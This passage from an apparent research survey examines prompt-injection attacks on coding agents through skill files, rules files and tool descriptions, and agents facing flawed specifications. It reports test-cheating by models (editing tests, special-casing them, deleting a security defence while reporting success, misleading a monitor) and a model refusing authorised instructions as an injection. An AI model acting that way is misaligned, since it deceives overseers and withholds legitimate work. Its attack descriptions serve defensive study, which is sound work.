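The paper's figures for the middle column conflict. Its text gives a range of 41.0% to 79.0% for all the models tested, while its full results table, used here, gives 8.6% to 67.6%. The table's percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 139 pairings, a count that also appears elsewhere in the paper, so they appear to come from actual counts. But 139 doesn't match 126 either, and the exact rates need confirmation.

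Opus 4.5 had the strangest results. It carried out 26.6% of the context-dependent instructions when the system prompt did not mention them, but only 1.4% when the system prompt expressly allowed them. Its explanations show that it noticed the policy and the skill both pointed to the same unfamiliar server, concluded that an attacker had written both, and called the policy an injection. The policies did resemble injections, since each opened with an official-sounding heading and closed with an order to comply. Still, a company that really wanted the backups would not have got them. The 1.4% is the rate at which the model followed authorised instructions, so it is not a sign of good security.

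Haiku 4.5's low rates may partly reflect a failure to get far enough in the tasks, rather than resistance. Without a policy, it completed 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5.

Attack success also depended on where the instruction appeared in the skill. A skill's short description goes into the system prompt at the start of a session, before the user's task. With no policy, adding a sentence to the description raised the average attack success rate for three models from 46.8% to 64.5%. Moving the harmful action from the skill's text into a bundled script raised the rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. The agent often ran the script without opening it.

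Schmotz and colleagues also moved obvious injections to five different positions in the skill file and counted how often at least one position worked. For GPT-5.2, at least one worked in 38.9% of cases, compared with 18.3% for single runs. They conclude that position drives much of the variation. However, some of the increase comes simply from having five attempts, and no condition repeated the same position five times for comparison. An attacker could still benefit from trying several positions, because they can publish more than one version of a skill.

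### Open and disguised text

In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, several models carried out 40% or more of the obvious injections. But when Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJect*, wrote harmful commands directly into 100 skills and ran them in Claude Code with four models, none of the attacks worked for any model or kind of harm. Disguised versions succeeded 80.7% of the time on average, ranging from 47.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.2% with GLM-4.7.

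The two findings are compatible because Schmotz and colleagues use "obvious" to describe an action's effect, not the instruction's wording. An instruction to run a file check counts as obvious if the check deletes everything, even though the sentence looks harmless. Jia and colleagues reran part of that benchmark with the harm in a bundled script and measured an average attack success rate of 32.3% across their four models. With the same skills and scripts but a better disguise, the average was 69.1%. Success therefore rose with the quality of the disguise, from zero for text that hid nothing.

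The disguised attacks were also adaptive, whereas the open ones were not. A transfer test suggests that adaptation explains only part of the gap. Skills that the researchers had prepared against GLM-4.7 and reused unchanged against Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded 35.8% of the time, compared with 0% for open text.

Stronger models resisted the attacks better but remained vulnerable. On 30 of the skills, disguised attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 29.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 95.8% with DeepSeek-V4-flash. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both date from the first half of 2026.

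Jia and colleagues also collected malicious skills that other people had posted publicly and ran them on four agents. The agents refused or ignored all but a small fraction of the planted instructions. Good results on such samples are weak evidence that an agent would resist a careful attacker.

### Agents that said they would run the command

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) reports similarly high rates for skill files. The researchers, a different group from the one behind TrojanBench, worked with Transurban, an Australian toll-road company. They tested Gemini CLI with gemini-3-flash and Qwen Code with qwen3-coder-plus, both available to Transurban's engineers.

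Like Liu and colleagues, they started from Atomic Red Team. Six language models each wrote innocent-sounding one-sentence descriptions for 471 Linux commands, which gave 2,826 skill files. Every file presented its command as a required check before other work. The user always asked the agent to look at the available skills first and then build a simple web app. The agents had 120 seconds and didn't need approval to run any command.

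Yang and colleagues report success in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs for Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% for Qwen Code. The lower figure in each range counts only the runs that an automated panel judged successful. The higher figure also includes runs where the panel missed a clear promise to run the command but a fixed rule detected it.

A run counted as a success if the agent said it would run the command. A separate check confirmed that the command was actually run in one of 5,629 runs. The researchers attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which usually stopped the agent before it could run the command it had announced. That is plausible, but it leaves open how many agents would have run the command, since an agent can still stop when it opens the script and sees what it does. The 96% for Gemini CLI measures stated compliance, and it would be wrong to quote it as the share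 of runs in which the agent did harm.

The model that wrote the description hardly mattered. Rates for Gemini CLI stayed between 95.5% and 96.8% across the six models, and Llama-3-8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, did as well as the commercial models. But each model wrote only one sentence within the same template. Yang and colleagues call that template conservative and treat their rates as a lower bound. Liu and colleagues' follow-up suggests it may instead be one of the more effective templates, because their attacks nearly stopped working once they dropped the language that made the step compulsory.

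The type of action mattered more for Qwen Code than for Gemini CLI. Qwen Code agreed to 87.2% of the commands for gaining initial access but only 38.5% of those for sending data out, while Gemini CLI agreed to about 95% of both. Data theft also had the lowest rate in Liu and colleagues' tests in Cursor, at 55.6%. Some agents apparently treat network transfers as unusual in ordinary coding work.

Few attacks failed because an agent recognised the danger. One person sorted the 843 failures:

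| What the agent did | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the planted step | 44 | 377 |
| Mentioned it but neither agreed nor refused | 50 | 186 |
| Called it irrelevant to the task | 0 | 74 |
| Recognised it as unsafe | 17 | 95 |

Agents explicitly recognised the attack in 112 runs, or 1.99% of the total. In half of the failed attacks, the agent never mentioned the malicious step. These failures aren't evidence of a defence, because an agent that overlooks a malicious instruction once may notice and follow it another time. The 74 runs in which Qwen Code called the step irrelevant are more encouraging, because the agent compared the instruction with what the user wanted, which it can do without recognising an attack.

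### Three judges, one set of transcripts

The panel consisted of three small open-weight models, and each classified every transcript by whether the agent had committed to the command. Their classifications differ greatly for Qwen Code.

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate according to Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Success rate according to Mistral-7B | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Success rate according to Gemma-2-9B | 95.5% | 72.3% |
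| Majority of the three | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 | −0.06 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Its formula is

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

where *A* is the observed agreement, the average share of pairs of judges who gave the same verdict on a run. *E* is the agreement expected if every verdict were a random draw at the panel's overall rate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

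For Qwen Code, 63.2% of the three judges' verdicts were "success", so two verdicts drawn at random would match about 53% of the time (0.632² + 0.368²). A kappa of −0.06 implies that pairs of judges agreed about 51% of the time, slightly less than chance. For Gemini CLI, 93.4% of verdicts were "success", so chance alone gives 88% agreement. The judges agreed about 94% of the time, which closes roughly half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement and gives a kappa of 0.51. When nearly every run has the same outcome, even judges who rarely disagree get a moderate kappa.

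The negative value reflects the judges' very different thresholds for success, not random voting. Qwen Code often mentioned the planted step and then turned to the web app without saying whether it would run the command. Llama-3-8B counted most such runs as successes, but Mistral-7B didn't. Calculating chance agreement from each judge's own rate of "success" verdicts lowers it to 44%, a little below the observed 51%.

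A majority vote doesn't remove this problem. In at least 72% of the Qwen Code runs, Llama-3-8B's label was yes and Mistral-7B's was no, so Gemma-2-9B's label decided the result. The panel's figure of 71.6% therefore mostly reflects one model's labels. Better support for the figure comes from one of the researchers, who labelled 180 of the disputed Qwen Code runs without seeing the panel's votes and agreed closely with the majority (a kappa of 0.85). The estimate based on those labels is 70.9%, with a 95% interval of 65.6% to 75.7%, though it still depends on one person's reading of ambiguous transcripts.

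A study with a single judge could have reported 22%, 72% or 95% for the same runs of the same agent, depending on the judge. The gap between agents also depends on the judge. Gemini CLI looks 2 percentage points worse than Qwen Code according to Llama-3-8B and 65 points worse according to Mistral-7B. A confidence interval wouldn't reflect this, because it covers variation between runs and not a judge's threshold.

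Using a stronger judge isn't enough. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini settle the disputed runs, but on Qwen Code it agreed with the human labels less well than the panel did (a kappa of 0.59) because it tended to judge the final outcome rather than what the agent had promised. A single judge can be adequate if people have checked a sample of its verdicts on the same kind of transcript. It also helps to ask a question with an observable answer, such as whether a key reached the researchers' server in *CARI*. Peng and colleagues' patch experiments instead relied on a model to decide whether the code contained a weakness.

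### A skill file that unlocks forbidden answers

*Poisoned Skills* (Manjusha and Emani, October 2026) reports an average of 45% for skill files, but it tested a simple question-answering agent, not coding agents. The agent's system prompt came from a Markdown file, the plain-text format of most skill files. Manjusha and Emani put a jailbreak, a text meant to make the model ignore its safety training, into the file and asked seven open-weight models 270 questions on forbidden topics such as malware and physical harm.

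The models gave a forbidden answer 0.5% of the time with an ordinary system prompt. With the altered file, the average rose to 44.8%, ranging from 13.7% for GLM-5.3-flash to 68.9% for Gemma 4. The agent answered each question in one turn and ran no commands.

The harmful request in this experiment came from the user, and the file only stopped the model from refusing. In the other skill experiments, the user asked for something harmless and the file added the harm. Manjusha and Emani didn't test the same jailbreak in a user's message, so their result doesn't show whether it works better in a skill file. A single safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, scored all the answers, and the researchers leave checking its scores against human judgement to future work.

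### Tool descriptions

Each tool an agent can use comes with a description of what it does and how to call it. An attacker who runs a tool server can hide instructions in these descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025) calls this tool poisoning, a term it takes from the security company Invariant Labs. A poisoned description can affect the model before the agent has used the tool, because the model reads descriptions to decide which tool to use, whereas a planted tool output reaches the model only after the tool has been used.

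There is less evidence on how coding agents respond to malicious tool descriptions than to the other carriers. *QueryIPI* (2025) tested such descriptions on simulations of five coding agents, including Cursor, Copilot and Cline. In its best setting, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an existing method. The researchers scored only the agent's first response and did not run any tools. They say the descriptions also worked on the real products.

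*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested real products against four kinds of poisoned tool description, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a secondary source. The descriptions tried to make the agent read files, call other tools, create deceptive links or run remote scripts. Cursor 1.6.45 was unsafe against all four, and several other products accepted altered descriptions without adequate checks. These results need to be confirmed in the paper itself, and the Cursor result covers only one old version.

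Two studies of general tool-using agents help explain why attacks through tool descriptions work. In *MCPXKIT* (2025), agents chose tools largely by their descriptions, without considering what the tools did. Two attacks that exploited this succeeded more than 70% of the time, but each case had only ten runs, and 7 successes in 10 is compatible with a long-run rate from 40% to 89%. *MCPTox* reports that attack texts written for tool outputs became much less effective when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. As in *CARI*, the effect of a planted text seems to depend on how well it fits the place where the agent finds it.

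### Why these rates don't form a ranking

The headline rates are 96% for skill files in Gemini CLI, 87% for tool descriptions, 84% for rules files in Cursor and 45% for skill files in the question-answering agent. Changing one choice within a single study can move the rate by more than the 51-point gap between the highest and lowest of these figures, so they don't show that some carriers are more dangerous than others.

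| Choice that changed | Setting | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required: execution or a promise | Yang and colleagues, both agents | 0.02% | 85% |
| Judge | Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 22.4% | 94.8% |
| Framing of the planted step | Liu and colleagues, Cursor | 0% | 85% |
| Openness of the text | Jia and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 47.0% |
| Model | Manjusha and Emani | 13.7% | 68.9% |
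| Editor | Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 73.9% or 76.8% |

The headline studies differ in nearly all of these respects. None of them tested the same agent with the same line in a rules file, a skill file and a tool description. The difference between 84% and 96% could therefore come entirely from the scoring, the model or the wording, rather than from where the line was placed.

Studies that run one set of cases on many agents avoid part of this problem. *AgentS4D* (2026) ran 328 cases on 20 pairings of harness and model, with risks placed in documents, web pages, tools, skills and other sources. These were workspace agents, which do office work as well as coding. Unsafe actions occurred in 4,461 of 6,560 runs (68%), and their frequency depended on both the pairing and the way the risk reached the agent. The agent also finished the user's task in 4,344 of the unsafe runs, so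 a user who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 450 tasks and found larger differences between models than between harnesses, and the harness differences depended on the model. Its highest rate was 68.44%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex.

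## Experiments with specifications that are wrong without an attacker

A coding task can mislead an agent even if nobody has tampered with it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. In 156 of them (21%), the main fault was a description that omitted something the tests required or contradicted the tests. People wrote these descriptions specifically for the benchmark, so everyday bug reports are unlikely to be more complete.

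Four kinds of defect come up in the experiments. The Django task in this table is real, and the other examples are simplified illustrations.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | A Django task asks for a warning when a program uses an outdated function. The test checks the exact wording, which the description never gives. |
| False statement | A bug report blames the parser for a crash that the file reader causes. |
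| Conflict between description and tests | The description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers. A test requires it to reject 7. |
| Irrelevant or misleading cue | A note on repairing a damaged database also asks the reader to save the computer's kernel version to a file. |

An agent can find a conflict by comparing the description with the tests, and a false statement by checking it against the code. Missing information may show up as a choice the task doesn't settle. An irrelevant cue is harder to notice because it contradicts nothing, so the agent has to consider whether the user's goal calls for it.

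The categories overlap, as the Django example from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) shows. The paper counts a task as underspecified if a solver could get necessary information only from the reference solution or the tests. The Django task fits that definition, but human annotators blamed the test because it would reject a correct warning worded differently.

### How defects distort benchmark scores

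Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in two main ways. A language model compared each description with the tests and the reference solution, and four agent set-ups attempted every task so that another model could judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks. To test a rewritten description, a second engineer who had not seen the original solved the task from the new text alone. The benchmark shrank from 731 tasks to 642.

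| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description leaves out | 119 | 22 | Correct solutions fail |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct solutions fail |
| The grading program or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 | Correct solutions fail |
| The description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
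| The tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The total of 480 repaired or discarded tasks (66%) overstates how many were broken. In 223 of them, the engineers changed only grading files, for instance to run fewer unrelated tests, and in 15 others their edits fixed no defect. Dan and colleagues also cite an OpenAI audit that estimated about 30% of the tasks were broken.

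The 15 contradictions include false statements. In ten tasks, the engineers corrected the description. They dropped the other five because the fix required changing the tests, which they had decided not to rewrite. The count leaves out false statements that no test exposed.

One task was to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the description by using the folder name, and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample". None of the original set-ups solved this task, but all five systems did once the description included the missing rule. A benchmark that counts such a task as a failure measures how well the agent guesses what the test's author had in mind.

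On the corrected set, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of tasks and failed four. The weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. Leading agents of 2026 can therefore solve nearly all of these tasks when the description is correct, although they may remember some of the published fixes from training.

Scores can also be too high. Before the researchers blocked network access, one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks once GitHub was blocked. When a hidden test contradicts the description, an agent can pass only by guessing, remembering the published fix or finding it online, so a pass is evidence against the agent.

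### Tests altered to be impossible

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turned this idea into a measurement. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests so that they contradicted the task descriptions. A "one-off" alteration changes a single expected result, so that a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass the test. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds the false one, so that the function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

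For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test against the reference solution and an empty patch, and kept the test only if both failed. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the test files. They had up to ten attempts, and after each failed one the harness showed them which tests had failed. The main prompt told them to implement the description, leave the tests alone and, if a test was wrong, stop and explain why.

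A solution that follows the description fails the altered test. To pass, an agent must either write code that departs from the description or interfere with the tests. The pass rate normally measures skill, but here the researchers call it a cheating rate, and the ideal is 0%.

This reasoning is strongest for conflicting tests, because no legitimate function returns two different values for the same input. For one-off tests, it holds only if the description determines what the altered value should be. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, made one-off alterations in the same style to 349 SWE-bench tasks and judged that 51 of them (15%) concerned behaviour the description doesn't cover. An agent that passes one of those altered tests has written wrong code but hasn't disobeyed the description.

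GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The other models in the main comparison (o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7) passed between 39% and 70% of the one-off tasks. Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but in their results Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. The study covered eight models from a few companies, so differences in training could explain the pattern as well as differences in ability.

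The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the test files in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their solutions detected the test and returned the result it required, and others counted how often a function had run and changed the answer accordingly. In one run, GPT-5 created an object that would compare as equal to any text.

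The cheating rate doesn't distinguish agents that tell the user what they did from agents that don't. In one run, Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug correctly and worked out that the test was wrong. It then reversed the test, against its instructions, and mentioned this in its final summary. A user who read that summary would know about the bad test, but a user given GPT-5's all-purpose object might never find out.

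Following a wrong test can do damage. Biyani and Dvijotham describe a task in which the agent was asked to keep a defence against session fixation, where an attacker gets a victim to log in under a session identifier the attacker already knows. After they altered the test, the agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

Evidence on newer models is thinner. A summary graphic in *SpecGuard* gives GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, a cheating rate of 81% on SWE-bench. Biyani and Dvijotham don't explain how they measured it, so the figure needs confirmation and can't safely be compared with GPT-5's 76%. Dan and colleagues saw related behaviour in Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Inkling. When these models couldn't download a package, they sometimes forged one that satisfied the grading program, though their paper describes only a handful of cases.

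### Prompts, test access and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues varied the agents' working conditions to see what reduced cheating. In the loosest prompt, they told the agent to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the test files unchanged. A second loose prompt left out the instruction to pass the tests. In the strict prompt, used for the main results, they told the agent to look for flawed tests and to stop if it found one. Each cell shows the cheating rate on conflicting tasks before and after the change.

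| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a loose prompt to the strict one | LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | over 85% to 33% | not given |
| From a loose prompt to the strict one | SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | not given | 55% to 50% |
| Adding a way to stop and report | SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | much smaller effect |

The strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but had little effect on real projects. Telling the agent to ask for a person's help if it found an error in the task worked far better on the real projects. The agent could do this by submitting a set phrase, which ended the run.

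Given that large effect, some of GPT-5's headline rate of 54% may come from the original harness, which gave agents no way to finish with a report. The strict prompt told them to stop and report the problem, but the harness required a fixed number of turns, so an agent that did this got back a list of failing tests and another turn. Repeated feedback explains only part of the cheating, since allowing several submissions raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%. Opus 4.1 also went on cheating when it could have stopped, so a reporting channel isn't enough for every model.

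Hiding the tests reduced passes to almost zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from solutions general enough to satisfy an unexpected test. But agents solved fewer of the original tasks when they couldn't see the tests. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Opus 4.1. It didn't stop agents from writing code that recognises a test and returns the required answer.

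Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, acting as monitors that checked the finished work, detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench and 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one SWE-bench run, Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct fix, then reversed it after the altered test failed. It justified the change on the grounds of backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted that explanation.

### Proving a conflict before the agent starts

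SpecGuard looks for the conflict before a coding agent begins work. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a small Lean program that represents the intended behaviour. A second model translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right. A third writes a connector that runs the first model's program on each test's inputs and compares the result with what the test requires.

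Biyani and Dvijotham give an example from Django. The description asks for years with four digits, so the Lean program turns the year 1 into "0001". The altered test requires "001". The connector runs the program on the year 1, the results differ, and Lean certifies the mismatch. In symbols, the certificate establishes

¬∃*f* (Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*))

which means that no function *f* satisfies both the formal description and the formal test. Anyone can recheck the proof without trusting the models that wrote its parts. But the proof concerns the Lean versions, and somebody still has to judge whether they match the English description and the original test.

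The researchers ran SpecGuard on 349 altered tasks, three times with GPT-5.6 Sol and once each with Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It detected the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 task-runs (62%). Some of these detections come from running the Lean program rather than from a full proof. The rate of certified conflicts ranged from 47.0% to 51.1% across the models.

They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the same tasks directly, by majority vote over five attempts.

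| Method with GPT-5.6 Sol | Conflict found | Conflict missed | No verdict | False alarms on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Direct judgement | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |
| SpecGuard with the original tests as well | 73.9% | 4.9% | 21.2% | not given |

Direct judgement found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms, but it also wrongly cleared nearly five times as many conflicted tasks. Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise this last difference, which arises because SpecGuard returns "inconclusive" for many of the tasks that direct judgement wrongly clears. A developer who used SpecGuard and held back the inconclusive tasks as well as the flagged ones would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks and roughly 24% of the sound ones.

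Most of SpecGuard's failures occurred in connecting the formal description to the tests. Of the 793 task-runs without a correct detection, 602 ended with that connection missing or incomplete, 153 ended in a wrong verdict, and 38 broke down for other reasons. The researchers audited 99 of the wrong verdicts and traced 69% to the connection, 20% to the formal description, 8% to the translation of the tests, and none to Lean's proof checking.

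The difficulty arises because the model that formalises the description is deliberately kept from seeing the tests, since it might otherwise copy the error that SpecGuard is meant to find. Working separately, the two models may represent the same situation differently. Suppose a test creates three customer records, deletes one and counts the rest, while the formal description represents only one record. The connector must then reconstruct the test's situation in terms that the description lacks. If it simplifies the situation to fit, Lean will correctly prove something about the wrong case.

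The results by task type fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong verdict in 0.8% of runs where the behaviour depended only on explicit inputs, and in 27.4% of runs where the behaviour depended on stored project data. Providing the original tests alongside the altered ones raised detection by 17 to 25 percentage points across the four models, because comparing them shows which value is in dispute. A project's version history often contains the earlier test, so a tool in practical use could sometimes make the same comparison.

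A certificate can be valid but uninformative. One person with experience in Lean inspected 60 successful certificates and found 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. In one of the spurious certificates, the connector returned "fail", which was the right verdict, but it never read what the test required, so the proof gave no reason to believe the verdict.

SpecGuard did less well on mistakes that developers had made themselves. The researchers collected 22 human-confirmed conflicts from GitHub projects. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard found nine (eight with a certificate), wrongly cleared one, and gave no verdict on 12. With so few cases, this result is compatible with a long-run detection rate anywhere from about 23% to 61%.

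### Needed cues beside irrelevant requests

ImpossibleBench and SpecGuard treat the description as correct and complete. Users often leave things out, as in CIPR's very short requests, and expect the agent to find the rest in the project. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find the missing details without obeying all the other instructions they come across.

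Their Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB) starts from the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers removed details from each request until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve the task. They put the missing details, called the cue, in a file or command output that agents usually read. Beside the cue they placed a distractor, a plausible but unneeded instruction that leaves a trace if the agent carries it out. They excluded six tasks that an agent could still solve without the cue.

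In one task, the user asks for missing records from a damaged database. According to a note in the project, a log file is corrupted and there should be 11 records. The note also includes a request to save the computer's kernel version. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the information about the log. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also saved the kernel version, while Opus 4.7 ignored that request because it hadn't come from the user.

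The score combines two measures. Cue use, *U*, is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could solve with the full request. Distractor resistance, *R*, is the share of runs in which it saw the distractor and did not act on it. Task alignment is their product:

*T* = *U* × *R*

For GPT-5.5, *T* is 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.23. An agent that ignored everything it found would score about zero because it would have almost no cue use, despite perfect resistance. An agent that obeyed everything would also score about zero, because it would have no resistance. The two rates cover different sets of runs, so *T* is an index rather than the share of runs that went well.

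All ten models ran in the same harness, three times per task.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Cue use | Distractor resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| GLM-5 | 53% | 66% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45% | 63% | 24% | 15% |
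| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 64% | 28% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 57% | 34% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 61% | 45% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

Most of the differences in alignment come from resistance, which ranged from 12% to 94%, while cue use ranged from 57% to 85%. Agents that failed usually completed both the user's task and the extra one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 performed almost equally well on the original tasks but differed greatly in resistance, so better programming skill doesn't by itself produce this kind of judgement.

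Opus 4.7 said it ignored the kernel request because the request didn't come from the user, but it used the cue, which didn't come from the user either. Ranking sources can't produce that result, because both lines came from the same note. The agent has to judge whether each line helps with what the user asked for.

Distractors were also harder to resist when they were more relevant. MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of those unrelated to the task, 68% of those that fitted the surrounding project and 50% of those tailored to the task. In tests on MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.6, placing the cue beside a distractor made agents 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to act on the distractor.

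Distractors in TAB do no harm, and some developers might not mind if an agent saved a version number because of an instruction in a project file. Low resistance therefore shows that an agent will do unrequested work, which is a weaker finding than showing that it will do damage.

### The cost of ignoring what the agent reads

Mavali and colleagues also tested six prompt-injection defences, programs that filter the text an agent finds, on three of the models. All six reduced the number of distractors the agent carried out, but most also prevented it from finishing its work.

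The clearest case is SIC, a defence that uses a language model to rewrite suspicious instructions before the agent sees them. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut how often the agent carried out the distractor from 65% of runs to 3%. It also cut the share of tasks solved from 36% to 1%, because it removed the cue along with the distractor, so counting only blocked instructions would have made it look nearly perfect.

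Reminders and markers around the text let the agent finish more tasks but blocked fewer distractors. One defence, Task Shield, did well on both measures with GPT-5.4 mini, where the distractor rate fell to 7% and the agent still solved 33% of tasks, but not with MiniMax M2.7 or Qwen 3.6. Task Shield has the defended model judge whether an instruction is relevant, so its success probably depends on how well that model judges relevance.

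Wallace and colleagues' rule is to treat every instruction in tool output as misaligned. On TAB, an agent that followed this rule would not be misled by distractors, but it could not do most of the tasks. Users could avoid this problem by writing out every request in full, but they would then have to do much of the investigation that agents are meant to do.

### Edits that arrive during the work

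In TAB, the misleading text is there from the start, but developers also change files while an agent is working on them. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that users made changes in 59.0% of a collection of real coding sessions. It then tested how nine models respond when such a change conflicts with the task.

The researchers used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. For each task, a separate agent wrote a small, plausible edit to code that matters for the fix. The edits averaged about seven lines. The researchers kept an edit only if it left the bug unsolved and made the reference solution fail when both were applied. When the agent being tested reached that part of the code, the harness applied the edit, with a message attributing the change to the user. It could do this up to three times in a run.

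The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, changes small enough to be ordinary variation between runs. Qwen3-Coder fell by 16.5 points. MiniMax M2.7 fell by 13.8 points and dropped from third place to eighth, so a model's rank on undisturbed tasks doesn't predict its rank when the specification is wrong.

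The interruption itself did little harm. In a control condition where the edit agreed with the task but didn't solve it, seven models lost 0.1 points on average, compared with 7.2 points for conflicting edits. Another test measured the effects of the message and the edit separately. The figures are changes in percentage points for up to three interventions.

| Intervention | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
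|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Edit only | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Both | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |

With 200 tasks, a change of two or three percentage points is four to six tasks, and only MiniMax M2.7's losses stand out. The changed code caused most of those losses, and telling the model about the edit didn't help.

In 63.3% of the runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved undisturbed, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Opus 4.8 kept that code in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with another wrong fix. Models that challenged the user's edit more often tended to lose less performance, but 28% of the runs that removed or replaced the edit still failed to solve the task.

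An agent that ignored all text from its surroundings would do badly here too. The edit is working code, so it changes what the program does even if the agent ignores it. If the agent relied on its first reading of the file, it would base its repair on code that no longer exists. It also cannot reverse every outside change, because a user's edit may be right. It has to read the file again, compare the change with the task and test the result.

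But keeping the user's code is not always a mistake, because the message told the agent that the user had made the change, and users have the authority to change their minds. The score depends only on the tests, so an agent that deferred to the user counts as a failure. In real work, it would often be best to ask the user about such a contradiction. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a later benchmark, covers changes of authority as well as changes to files. It starts its altered and unaltered runs from the same history so that chance differences in earlier steps can't affect the comparison.

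### When someone plants the defect

An agent that follows a wrong test will do so regardless of who wrote it. A hostile contributor who can change a test could get a security check removed without asking for the removal, as in the session-fixation example. TAB's results on placement also apply directly to attacks, because an attacker can put a request that fits the task beside information the agent needs. Giving agents a way to stop and report helps whether or not the error is deliberate.

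The detection results carry over less well to attacks. ImpossibleBench and SpecGuard depend on a contradiction, and a careful attacker has no reason to create one. For instance, a project with a substituted package can still pass every test. Malicious issues like those in Peng and colleagues' experiments put the insecure request in the description, which SpecGuard treats as the authority. If the tests don't check for the flaw, they agree with the description, so SpecGuard has no conflict to prove.

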